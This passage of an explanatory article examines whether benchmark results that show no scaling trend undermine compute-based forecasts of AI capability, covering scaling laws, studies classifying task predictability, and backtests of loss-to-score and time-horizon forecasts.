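# Whether benchmark results showing no scaling trend undermine compute-based forecasts of AI capabilities

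## What compute-based forecasts claim and what a no-trend result is

A compute-based forecast uses the computing power that goes into training AI systems as an input to predict what future systems will be able to do, or when. Such forecasts rest on the observation that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have tended to improve as developers made them bigger and trained them on more text with more computing power. On some tests, though, models trained with more computing power score no better than the rest. Critics take such results as evidence against the forecasts, while defenders answer that the tests are often at fault. Who is right in a given case depends on what the forecast assumes and what the test measured.

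### Compute, loss and the power law

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, a developer runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the largest training run as of 2023 at around 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude (factors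 of ten) more.

Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a test text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a task score, to compute, model size or data. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues found a power law:

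$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here C is compute, sensibly divided between model size and data, and C_c is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

Even this small reduction matters because the loss is a logarithm, so small cuts compound over a text, as Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. For the model with a loss of 3, the tenfold rise in compute lowers the loss to about 2.67 and raises the typical probability for the right token from 5% to about 7%. The probability of a whole 100-token passage rises by a factor of about 10¹⁴. Hanada also argues that the law owed its influence less to the size of the exponent than to its reach, since a trend that holds over many orders of magnitude lets a developer predict a large model's loss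 from the losses of small ones. Kaplan and colleagues reported that their law held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

The figure of 0.05 is now history. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* used a formula with no floor, so that loss could in principle fall to zero, but text is never perfectly predictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) put the floor in:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

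N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the floor, meaning the loss that no amount of scale removes. People often call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model trained to demonstrate it. With the exponents that Epoch AI takes from this work (0.34 and 0.28), and with compute split optimally between parameters and data, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute to the power −0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of that part. This differs from Kaplan's 11% partly because the 11% is a share of the whole loss. The difference still matters, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that a fit without the floor can easily understate the exponent more than twofold.

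### From compute to capability

Few people outside the laboratories care about loss itself. A forecast of what AI will do depends on three links: more compute lowers the loss, lower loss raises scores on tasks, and higher scores go with useful capability, such as the ability to repair a company's software.

The link from compute to loss is the best supported. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and found that it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on larger runs than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

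The next step in a compute-based forecast is to predict task scores from loss. A downstream task is one on which people test a model after training, such as answering exam questions, and a benchmark is a standard set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Lower loss does not mathematically guarantee better scores, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and skill at a particular task may matter for only a small fraction of that text. A model could lower its loss by getting better at names, dates and punctuation without improving at arithmetic.

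The link between loss and task scores is sometimes very tight. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases of it. On every task, all the runs fell on a single curve, with scores improving as loss fell. These were small models under one team's control, which is a very favourable setting. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%).

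A no-trend result is a finding that scores on a task show no clear relation to compute or model size across the models tested. It bears on the link from loss to score but not on the link from compute to loss, because the evidence for the second link is measured losses, not task scores. The same models can have losses that follow a power law and task scores that show no pattern.

Many tests plot scores directly against compute, which combines the link from compute to loss with the link from loss to score. If the models come from different developers, with different data and methods, those with more compute may not have lower loss, and there would then be no reason to expect higher scores from them. Measuring the same models' losses on the same text helps locate the failure. If loss falls with compute but scores stay flat, the link from loss to score is the one that failed.

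A no-trend result provides little evidence about the last link, from score to useful capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls the relationship between measurable quantities and general intelligence unclear. Language models largely drafted this RAND survey of the field, and researchers checked it. A missing trend in scores can understate progress, and a steep one can overstate it because developers may tune their models to a popular benchmark.

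### Four kinds of forecast

Forecasts differ in which links they use, and so in how much a no-trend result can hurt them.

The most modest compute-based forecasts predict only a model's loss. Developers use them to decide how large a model to build and how much text to buy before they commit to an expensive run. Researchers who study forecasting methods also prefer to work with loss. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test bed for methods that extrapolate to 20 times the compute of the runs they learn from, uses loss because it falls steadily with scale, which avoids "the unpredictable dynamics of downstream tasks". No benchmark result can refute a forecast that predicts only loss.

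Other forecasts go further and use compute to predict a model's score on a specific benchmark. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions for its performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It called the predictions very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method needs problems that several smaller models sometimes solve, so it can't predict performance on problems they always fail.

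How far ahead such forecasts are useful has to be tested. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found, for one group of models on one benchmark, that the forecasts were useful if the largest model in the fit used compute within about two orders of magnitude of the target model's. Beyond that, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable.

Some forecasters predict the best attainable score instead of the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates capability boundaries, the scores that only the best few per cent of models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses scores measured after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or rewards it for good answers.

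A no-trend result directly undermines a forecast of this kind if it comes from the benchmark being forecast, because there is no slope to extend. A no-trend result on another benchmark is at most a reason to be cautious about the forecast.

The most publicly debated compute-based forecasts estimate how much compute a transformative AI system would need (one whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution) and when developers will have it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated this requirement from biology. For one anchor, she assumed that a transformative model would do about as much computation as a human brain, then estimated the compute needed to train a model of that size. Other anchors start from the computation in a human lifetime or in all of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them with projections of spending, chip prices and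 algorithmic progress to get a median date of around 2050.

Benchmark scores play almost no part in Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that the forecast date was too late mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year, where Cotra had assumed about 30%. Cotra had expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of more than 200.

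Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from loss instead. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, treat the loss above the floor as a measure of how easily a judge could tell the model's writing from an expert's. If that gap were 0.01 per token, by their formula an ideal judge would need about 176 tokens to be 90% sure which was which. Epoch AI guesses that a human judge would need about 53 times as many, or about 9,300 tokens, which is longer than a typical scientific paper. The scaling law then converts the required gap into a required amount of compute, and projections of investment, hardware and algorithms convert that into a date. With its default settings, the forecasting model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presents these figures as what extrapolation implies, not as its authors' considered view.

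This forecast assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that a model whose work an expert cannot tell from another expert's must be at least as able as that expert. It therefore does not need a link from loss to task score, and a no-trend result does not contradict the calculation. Such a result might still weaken confidence in the assumption if models kept getting closer to human text overall without improving at some task that matters.

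**Trends over calendar time.** The last group of forecasts extrapolates from how capability has changed with models' release dates. The best known uses the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a human professional would need for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that more recent data suggest the pace may be picking up.

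The calculation does not include compute, but growth in compute underlies the trend. Sarma and colleagues also report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, training compute grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8 during each seven-month doubling of the time horizon. Algorithms, data and tools for agents also improved over those months, and the trend line cannot separate their effects from that of compute. Performance on a task could show no relation to compute among models from a single year and still improve from one year to the next. A separate weakness of these forecasts is that they need tasks hard enough to register progress, and METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

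### How researchers test for scaling

A scaling test measures whether scores on a family of related tasks rise with compute, and by how much. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues ran an unusually complete one at Apple, reported in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025).

The best models for testing a scaling trend come from one family, meaning models of several sizes that one developer trains in nearly the same way. Differences in their scores then have little to do with the training recipe (the data, architecture and methods, but not the amount of compute). Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments. For the main test, they trained every model on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers who train their own models can calculate the compute from the number of parameters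 and tokens, while those who test other companies' models often have to estimate it.

The researchers then scored the runs on twelve benchmarks. Guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, so they rescaled those scores to put chance at zero and a perfect result at one. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20. For the main fit, they also dropped runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because luck affects those scores more than skill does.

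To these scores Q they fitted a curve against compute C, with A and α set separately for each benchmark:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the score. With each tenfold increase, a score of 0.25 becomes 0.50, then about 0.71, then 0.84. Many earlier forecasts used two curves, one from compute to loss (or a similar measure) and another from that measure to the score. Krajewski and colleagues found that a single curve extrapolated better on their data, because errors compound across two curves.

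The last step, the backtest, matters most because a curve with adjustable parameters will fit almost anything. In a backtest, researchers fit the curve to smaller or earlier models and check it against larger or later ones that they held back. Here the fit used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the held-back runs used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by two percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. That is a good result, but it covers less than one order of magnitude of compute, and forecasts of transformative AI have to extrapolate much further.

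### What "no trend" means in such a test

The simplest test fits a straight line to benchmark scores against the logarithm of compute. The slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. "No trend" means that researchers cannot distinguish this slope from zero, and that using a model's compute to predict its score works no better than guessing the average. This can happen because scores do not change with compute, or because the test was too weak to detect a rise.

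"No trend" is also narrower than "no scaling law". Lourie and colleagues sorted the 28 tasks that did not improve predictably into five groups, only one of which is trendless. In three of the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, or rose too noisily to be of use. The last group showed what the paper calls breakthrough scaling, a sudden jump that is hard to foresee from smaller models. The 39% figure therefore doesn't mean that scale made no difference to the other 61% of tasks. Breakthrough tasks are especially easy to mistake for trendless ones, because a test that includes only models below the jump will find no trend.

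A no-trend result is always specific to the models tested and the test conditions, including how much inference compute (computing power used while working on a task) the testers allowed. Lourie and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. It looked trendless in one team's models because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another team's models, which covered a wider range of losses.

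## The case that no-trend results undermine the forecasts

Critics of compute-based forecasts can accept that more compute reliably lowers loss. They argue that forecasting capabilities also requires task scores to follow compute, either directly or through loss. On many tasks the scores do not, and nobody can reliably tell in advance on which tasks they will. So even a well-fitting compute curve does not justify predictions about what a future model will be able to do.

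This claim is harder to refute than "scale does not help" because it is weaker. A critic can agree that most abilities have improved as models grew and still deny that anyone could have predicted which would improve, by how much and when. A forecast that gives dates depends on being able to predict these things.

### How many tasks improve predictably

The best-known evidence is the count by Lourie and colleagues, who found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of 46 tasks. They did not train the models themselves. The scores came from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, whose models ranged from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gadre and colleagues had proposed a curve that links a model's error rate on a task, y, to its loss, L:

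$$y = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

When loss is very high, the last term is close to zero and the error rate is about ε, which on a multiple-choice test is roughly the error rate from guessing. As loss falls, the last term grows and the error rate drops. The constant k sets how far it drops, and γ sets how fast.

Lourie and colleagues plotted the scores on each task against loss, fitted this curve, and sorted the plots by eye into six classes. Because the horizontal axis is loss and not compute, any irregularity in the plots belongs to the link from loss to score. The paper shows the classes as groups of plots. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, listed the tasks in each group from the paper's first version, which gives these totals:

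| Class | What happens as loss falls | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Scores rise, with little variation around the trend | 18 | HellaSwag, MMLU, SQuAD |
| Trendless | Scores are flat, or too noisy to show a trend | 9 | MathQA, Understanding Fables |
| Noisy | Scores rise but vary greatly around the trend | 7 | LogiQA, simple arithmetic |
| Nonmonotonic | Scores switch between rising and falling | 6 | ARC-Challenge, COPA |
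| Inverse | Scores fall | 4 | SAT English, LSAT reading comprehension |
| Breakthrough | Scores start flat, jump, then level off | 2 | PubMedQA, computer science algorithms |

Only nine of the 46 tasks, about 20%, showed no trend, and some of those may have been too noisy to show one. Scores rose in some form on 27 tasks. But the noisy and breakthrough tasks also support the critics' argument about foresight, because their scores rose in ways a forecaster could not have extrapolated.

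The 39% figure depends on a judgement about what counts as "predictable". Robertson objected that the paper set no numerical threshold for the term, and had OpenAI's o3 model label the same plots four times under stricter and looser instructions. The number of tasks labelled predictable ranged from 3 to 30. Lourie and colleagues deliberately kept their definitions informal because they thought researchers could disagree about formal criteria as easily as about individual plots. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the figure more reliable. The evidence is stronger for 16 of the 46 tasks, where all four of o3's labels matched Lourie and colleagues' judgement that the pattern was not predictable. So even on a generous reading, about a third of the tasks were not predictable.

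SIQA, one of the noisy tasks in Robertson's list, should not be there. The testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct, and Lourie and colleagues say they leave the task out of their analyses for that reason. Without it, the count is 18 of 45, or 40%.

The small size of the models is a more serious limit. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The largest training run as of 2023 used more than a thousand times as much. A forecaster could not have extrapolated from the irregular scores of the small models, but the scores of large models may still follow a trend.

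Lourie and colleagues caution that their data came from two existing projects, which might share unnoticed biases. They also say that scaling laws for tasks are unreliable "under current practice", and compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how.

Two of the three have since worked on that practice. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see even the scaling law for loss. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. If too little tuning can hide the scaling law for loss, which is the best-supported link in the chain, it can presumably hide a link to task scores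 as well.

However, the 2026 paper repeats the critics' 39% figure and says that a well-chosen score reduces the irregularity without removing it. It also relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same data. This finding is useful for comparing two designs but less useful for forecasting, because it does not show what a model with a lower loss will be able to do.

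Some irregularity appears in larger models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) from five benchmarks, by an average of 28 percentage points. That average overstates the small models' advantage, because the researchers selected these problems on the basis that small models did better on them. Still, a benchmark's overall score can rise with scale while scores on a minority of its problems fall.

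### Why a forecaster cannot pick the predictable tasks

Forecasting only the tasks that scale well works only if those tasks still scale well when someone else trains the models, and Lourie and colleagues found that this is not guaranteed. They compared the models from Gadre and colleagues with 200 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from a second project, whose models had between 20 million and one billion parameters. The paper singles out three of the ten tasks the projects shared as showing different patterns. Among these, scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose in both sets of models, but the curves had different shapes and one was much noisier. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly in one set and moved up and down in the other.

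Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change how models compare. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their losses on a common text, called the validation text. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more mixed collection. Lourie and colleagues measured these models' losses on C4 and then on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the two groups of models fell on the same curve when C4 was the validation text. When code was the validation text, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, which asks questions in the form of a conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training text with one validation text and C4 with the other.

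The models and their answers were the same, and only the horizontal axis had changed. A likely reason for the different result is that RedPajama includes source code, so a model trained on it gets a lower loss on code without getting better at HellaSwag's questions about everyday scenes. At a given loss on code, the C4 model therefore scores higher on HellaSwag.

This is a problem for any forecast that uses loss as an intermediate step, because there is no single loss to use. However, the reversal concerns which training text is better, not whether more scale improves scores. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the training data and validation text fixed, but forecasters who pool models from many companies cannot.

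People were making a version of this argument before anyone had classified the tasks. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, tested whether a task's improvement from one step up in model size predicted its improvement from the next, and concluded that it did not. Readers replied that the test was too noisy to show this. Suppose a medium-sized model's true score is 50% but it gets 55% by luck. Its gain over the small model then looks five points too large, and the large model's gain over it looks five points too small. Luck alone therefore pushes the two gains in opposite directions, and one reader produced the same pattern from random numbers. The post asked the right question, but its evidence was weak.

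In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two versions of the idea that ability grows with compute. In the weak version, a model's error rate falls as a power law in compute, a claim that evidence could refute. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error rate falls. They argue that nothing could refute the strong version because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If they are right, the strong version cannot support a dated forecast, but a no-trend result cannot refute it either, since its defenders can always say that the ability has yet to emerge.

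A forecaster could predict an average over many tasks instead of results on single tasks, since averages are usually smoother. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and they warn that pooling results over a whole test set gives clean trends but hides differences between the groups within it. Forecasting an average is fine if the average is what matters. But predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job requires knowing about the abilities that job needs, and one of those could fail to improve while the average rises.

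### Hooker's small models

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, challenges the forecasts with an argument about the whole path from compute to performance, not just the link from loss to score that the classification of tasks concerns. Her argument grew out of a dispute about regulation. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questioned rules that single out models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and asked whether crossing that threshold changes how risky a model is.

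Hooker (2025), in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her main evidence is small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on the essay, Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and found that compact models consistently beat their larger predecessors.

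Her explanation is that much of the recent progress came from techniques that add little training compute. Developers fine-tuned models to follow instructions, trained them on people's preferences, and trained small models on the output of large ones. They also had models write out their reasoning before answering and let them look up documents. She also holds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, that many capabilities follow irregular curves, and that the curves are often based on too few models to be statistically convincing.

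These cases are strong evidence against inferring a model's ability from its size alone. If a model can match another more than 20 times its size, a regulator or forecaster who relies on size alone will make large mistakes.

Comparisons in which small models beat larger ones are weaker evidence about compute than about model size. Developers have been training small models on far more text than before, which raises training compute without raising size. Llama-3 8B took about 20 times as much training compute as the first Llama model of roughly the same size. The small models are also newer than the large ones they beat, so the comparisons mix the effect of scale with the effect of better methods. They cannot show that returns to scale are diminishing. That would require training large and small models with the same up-to-date recipe and finding that the large ones performed only slightly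 better.

Hooker's argument widens the uncertainty around a forecast date, but if anything it is a reason to expect an earlier date, not slower progress. If better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, a forecast based on when enough compute will be available gives a date that is too late. Cotra's forecast went wrong in this way.

### Kapoor and Narayanan in 2024

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in mid-2024, when people were talking about reaching artificial general intelligence by 2027. They noted that scaling laws predict a "better" model only in the sense of lower perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss (e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20). Users don't care about perplexity but about whether a model can do new things, and Kapoor and Narayanan held that no law governs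 that. Scale had brought new abilities so far, but they saw no guarantee that it would continue to.

They also gave a reason why it might stop. If models mostly learn tasks that are represented in their training data, then at some point the data will stop gaining new tasks, and more text will add little. Kapoor and Narayanan called the evidence incomplete, but leaned towards the sceptical view because models did poorly on tests built from unfamiliar tasks, the kind that François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to provide.

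A trend can also flatten without warning. After years of growth, processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s and aircraft speeds in the 1970s, because manufacturers decided that going faster was not worth the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence.

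The argument is still right that loss is not the same thing as ability, but the forecast attached to it has held up less well, because progress did not stop in 2024. That December, when commentators were declaring that scaling was over, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in a follow-up essay, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, that it was premature to pronounce model scaling dead. The time horizons of AI agents kept lengthening in 2025. The claim that scaling laws cover only loss also needs qualifying, because Krajewski and colleagues have fitted a law that predicts accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from compute, though they tested it on extrapolations of less than one order of magnitude.

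None of this settles whether scaling alone would have been enough, because developers also improved post-training and let models use more compute while working on a problem. Critics can attribute the gains to these additions, and defenders can answer that the additions are just more ways of using compute to improve ability.

### What the argument needs

A no-trend result can count against a forecast without being decisive. For it to carry the weight that critics put on it, the answer to each of these questions has to be yes:

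- Could the test have detected a trend as large as the one the forecast relies on?
- Would the score and the prompt have registered an improvement if there was one?
- Did the models differ mainly in compute, and not also in their data and training methods?
- Does the task tell us about the capabilities that the forecast is about, and not only about itself?
- Did the test measure the kind of compute that the forecast uses, whether that is pretraining compute alone or also the compute spent on post-training and on answering?

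## The case that the forecasts survive

Defenders of compute-based forecasts can accept most of the critics' evidence about single tasks, because forecasts of AI progress are often about an average over many tasks, or about what happens when a developer makes a model bigger and changes little else. In both settings, scores have followed compute closely enough for researchers to predict the scores of models they had left out of the fit. Such forecasts do not need every task to scale predictably, so it matters less how many of the 46 tasks fail to do so.

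### Averages are easier to predict than tasks

The first evidence for this comes from the models that the critics use. Gadre and colleagues, who trained them, had drawn a more hopeful conclusion. They used a formula to predict loss from compute, then used their curve to predict the average error rate on 17 of the 46 tasks from that loss. They fitted the curve to six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the average for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as the six combined.

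They repeated this for three training texts and also tried to predict some tasks one at a time. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

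If the true error rate were 40%, a miss of 2.94% would be about one percentage point, and a miss of 82% would be about 33 points.

The HellaSwag result is surprising because Lourie and colleagues counted HellaSwag among the predictable tasks. They were judging how smooth the curve looked with all the scores included, and a smooth curve can still bend at a point that can't be seen in small models' scores. Conversely, the 17-task average was predictable even though it includes COPA, where scores changed direction, and both of the breakthrough tasks.

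Averaging helps because misses in opposite directions cancel. If a forecaster misses each of 17 tasks by about eight points, and the misses are unrelated, the forecast of the average score will typically be off by about two points. Misses that share a cause may not cancel. If the forecast of loss is too optimistic, for example, the forecasts for all the tasks will be off in the same direction.

The 0.05% error also makes the method look more accurate than it is. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error for RedPajama rose to 10.64%. Without that model, the target model took more than 200 times as much compute as the models in the fit, instead of about 20 times. They also kept only the 17 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored ten or more points above chance. They report that adding tasks with near-chance scores does not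 invalidate the result, but this is weak evidence for the method because a score that stays at chance is easy to predict.

A more recent backtest reached a similar result with a different method. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecast performance on 17 tasks separately, using the model's loss on the correct answers instead of its loss on general text, and then combined the forecasts into a score for a wider suite called CORE. The predicted score for a held-out larger model was 0.384, and the actual score was 0.387.

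### Single benchmarks under one recipe

Some defenders go further and argue that single benchmarks are also predictable, as long as the training recipe stays fixed. The main evidence is the law of Krajewski and colleagues, −log Q = A/C^α, which predicts a benchmark score Q from training compute C. Its predictions for the held-out models were off by two points on average, and by as little as half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions. Some errors were larger relative to the score. On LBPP, a programming test with low scores, the 1.5-point error was 13% of the true score.

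The law assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. Developers often depart from this ratio, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fitted a second version, with separate terms for parameters N and tokens D:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This formula has the same shape as Chinchilla's without the constant term. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points on held-out runs. Those runs included every run at the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter.

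They also tried a more flexible curve that can change slope partway. Its predictions missed by 2.5 points on average, slightly more than the simple law's, but each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the smaller runs did not show which was right. The choice matters little when the target uses at most 6.7 times as much compute, but curves that agree over that range can diverge over a factor of a thousand.

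Krajewski and colleagues also found that extrapolating the law becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. Once a score has started rising, their method can predict how it will continue to rise, but it can't predict when a score still at chance will start to improve.

### How far ahead the backtests reach

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested how the distance to the target affects a forecast. It used Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and gave them 128 problems from GSM8K. On these the model has to write out an answer, not choose one from a list. The score was the pass rate at k, meaning the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The fitted law was:

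$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

E₀ is a floor, as in the Chinchilla formula, and all three fitted numbers depend on k.

The target was the largest model at the end of its training, after about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The researchers first fitted the law to models trained with very little compute, then added models trained with more, step by step, and predicted the target's performance each time. The forecasts were reliable over two orders of magnitude of compute with one or 100 attempts per problem, but over only about one and a half with 10,000 attempts.

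Even at close range, the error levelled off at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, with either one attempt or 100. For a true pass rate of 5%, that means a prediction somewhere between about 4% and 7%. This is accurate enough for planning a training run, but if the training compute of leading models keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, it will grow by two orders of magnitude in only about three years.

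The researchers also tried replacing compute with the probability a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The fitted numbers in that law were stable over about five orders of magnitude, which suggests the law could support longer forecasts. In the backtest, though, its predictions were about as accurate as those from compute. A forecaster would also have to predict that probability for a model nobody has trained.

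**Forecasting from models that score near zero.** *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has the most impressive result so far, extending the forecasting range to three orders of magnitude. It uses Delphi, a set of models trained on one data recipe with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP got between 0.5% and 2% of the problems right, so a tester with only those models would have reported no trend.

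The researchers made the problems easier by degrees. As a model wrote its answer, they combined its preferences for the next token with those of a stronger model that had seen the worked solution. A hint level, H, set how much weight the stronger model got. They then fitted one curve to compute and hints together:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\bigl(F,\; l + (u-l)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr)$$

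Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, l and u set its lower and upper limits, and F is the score level before scores start to rise sharply. More compute and more hints both move a model along the same S-curve. The hinted scores therefore show how fast accuracy rises with compute, even when the unhinted scores are all near zero. To forecast a larger model's score without hints, the researchers enter its compute and set H to zero.

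Using models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the accuracy of the 10²³ FLOP model to within three points of its actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores predicted only about half the true score, 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOP. The curve underestimated the effect of scale, as would a critic who took the small models' flat scores as evidence that compute doesn't help.

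When van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run at each compute level instead of averaging several, the mean error over nine fits rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. They also chose the general shape of the curve after seeing scores from all the models, including the largest. That makes their test less strict than OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, which OpenAI registered before training had finished.

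### From compute to the time horizon

The backtests so far concern benchmark scores. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same idea to METR's time horizon to estimate how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. Time horizon is closer than benchmark scores to what people want to know about AI agents.

They looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the models differ in compute but share nearly the same methods. They plotted log time horizon against log training compute and checked whether one slope would fit both families. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise estimated horizons from benchmark scores.

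After each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level, one shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The fit was worse at the high end of that range, possibly because the larger Llama models had no more training text than the smaller ones and so used their compute less efficiently. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss, the share of variation explained rose to 95%.

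The slope of log time horizon against log compute is about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. Compute growth of four- to sixfold a year would therefore multiply the horizon by about 1.9 to 2.3 a year. The historical trend, a doubling every seven months, multiplies it by about 3.3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for roughly 50% to 70% of that growth, and the rest has to come from better methods.

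Whitfill and colleagues handle those better methods with an assumption. They suppose that algorithms improve because developers spend compute on experiments, and that this spending grows in step with spending on training. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of total research compute:

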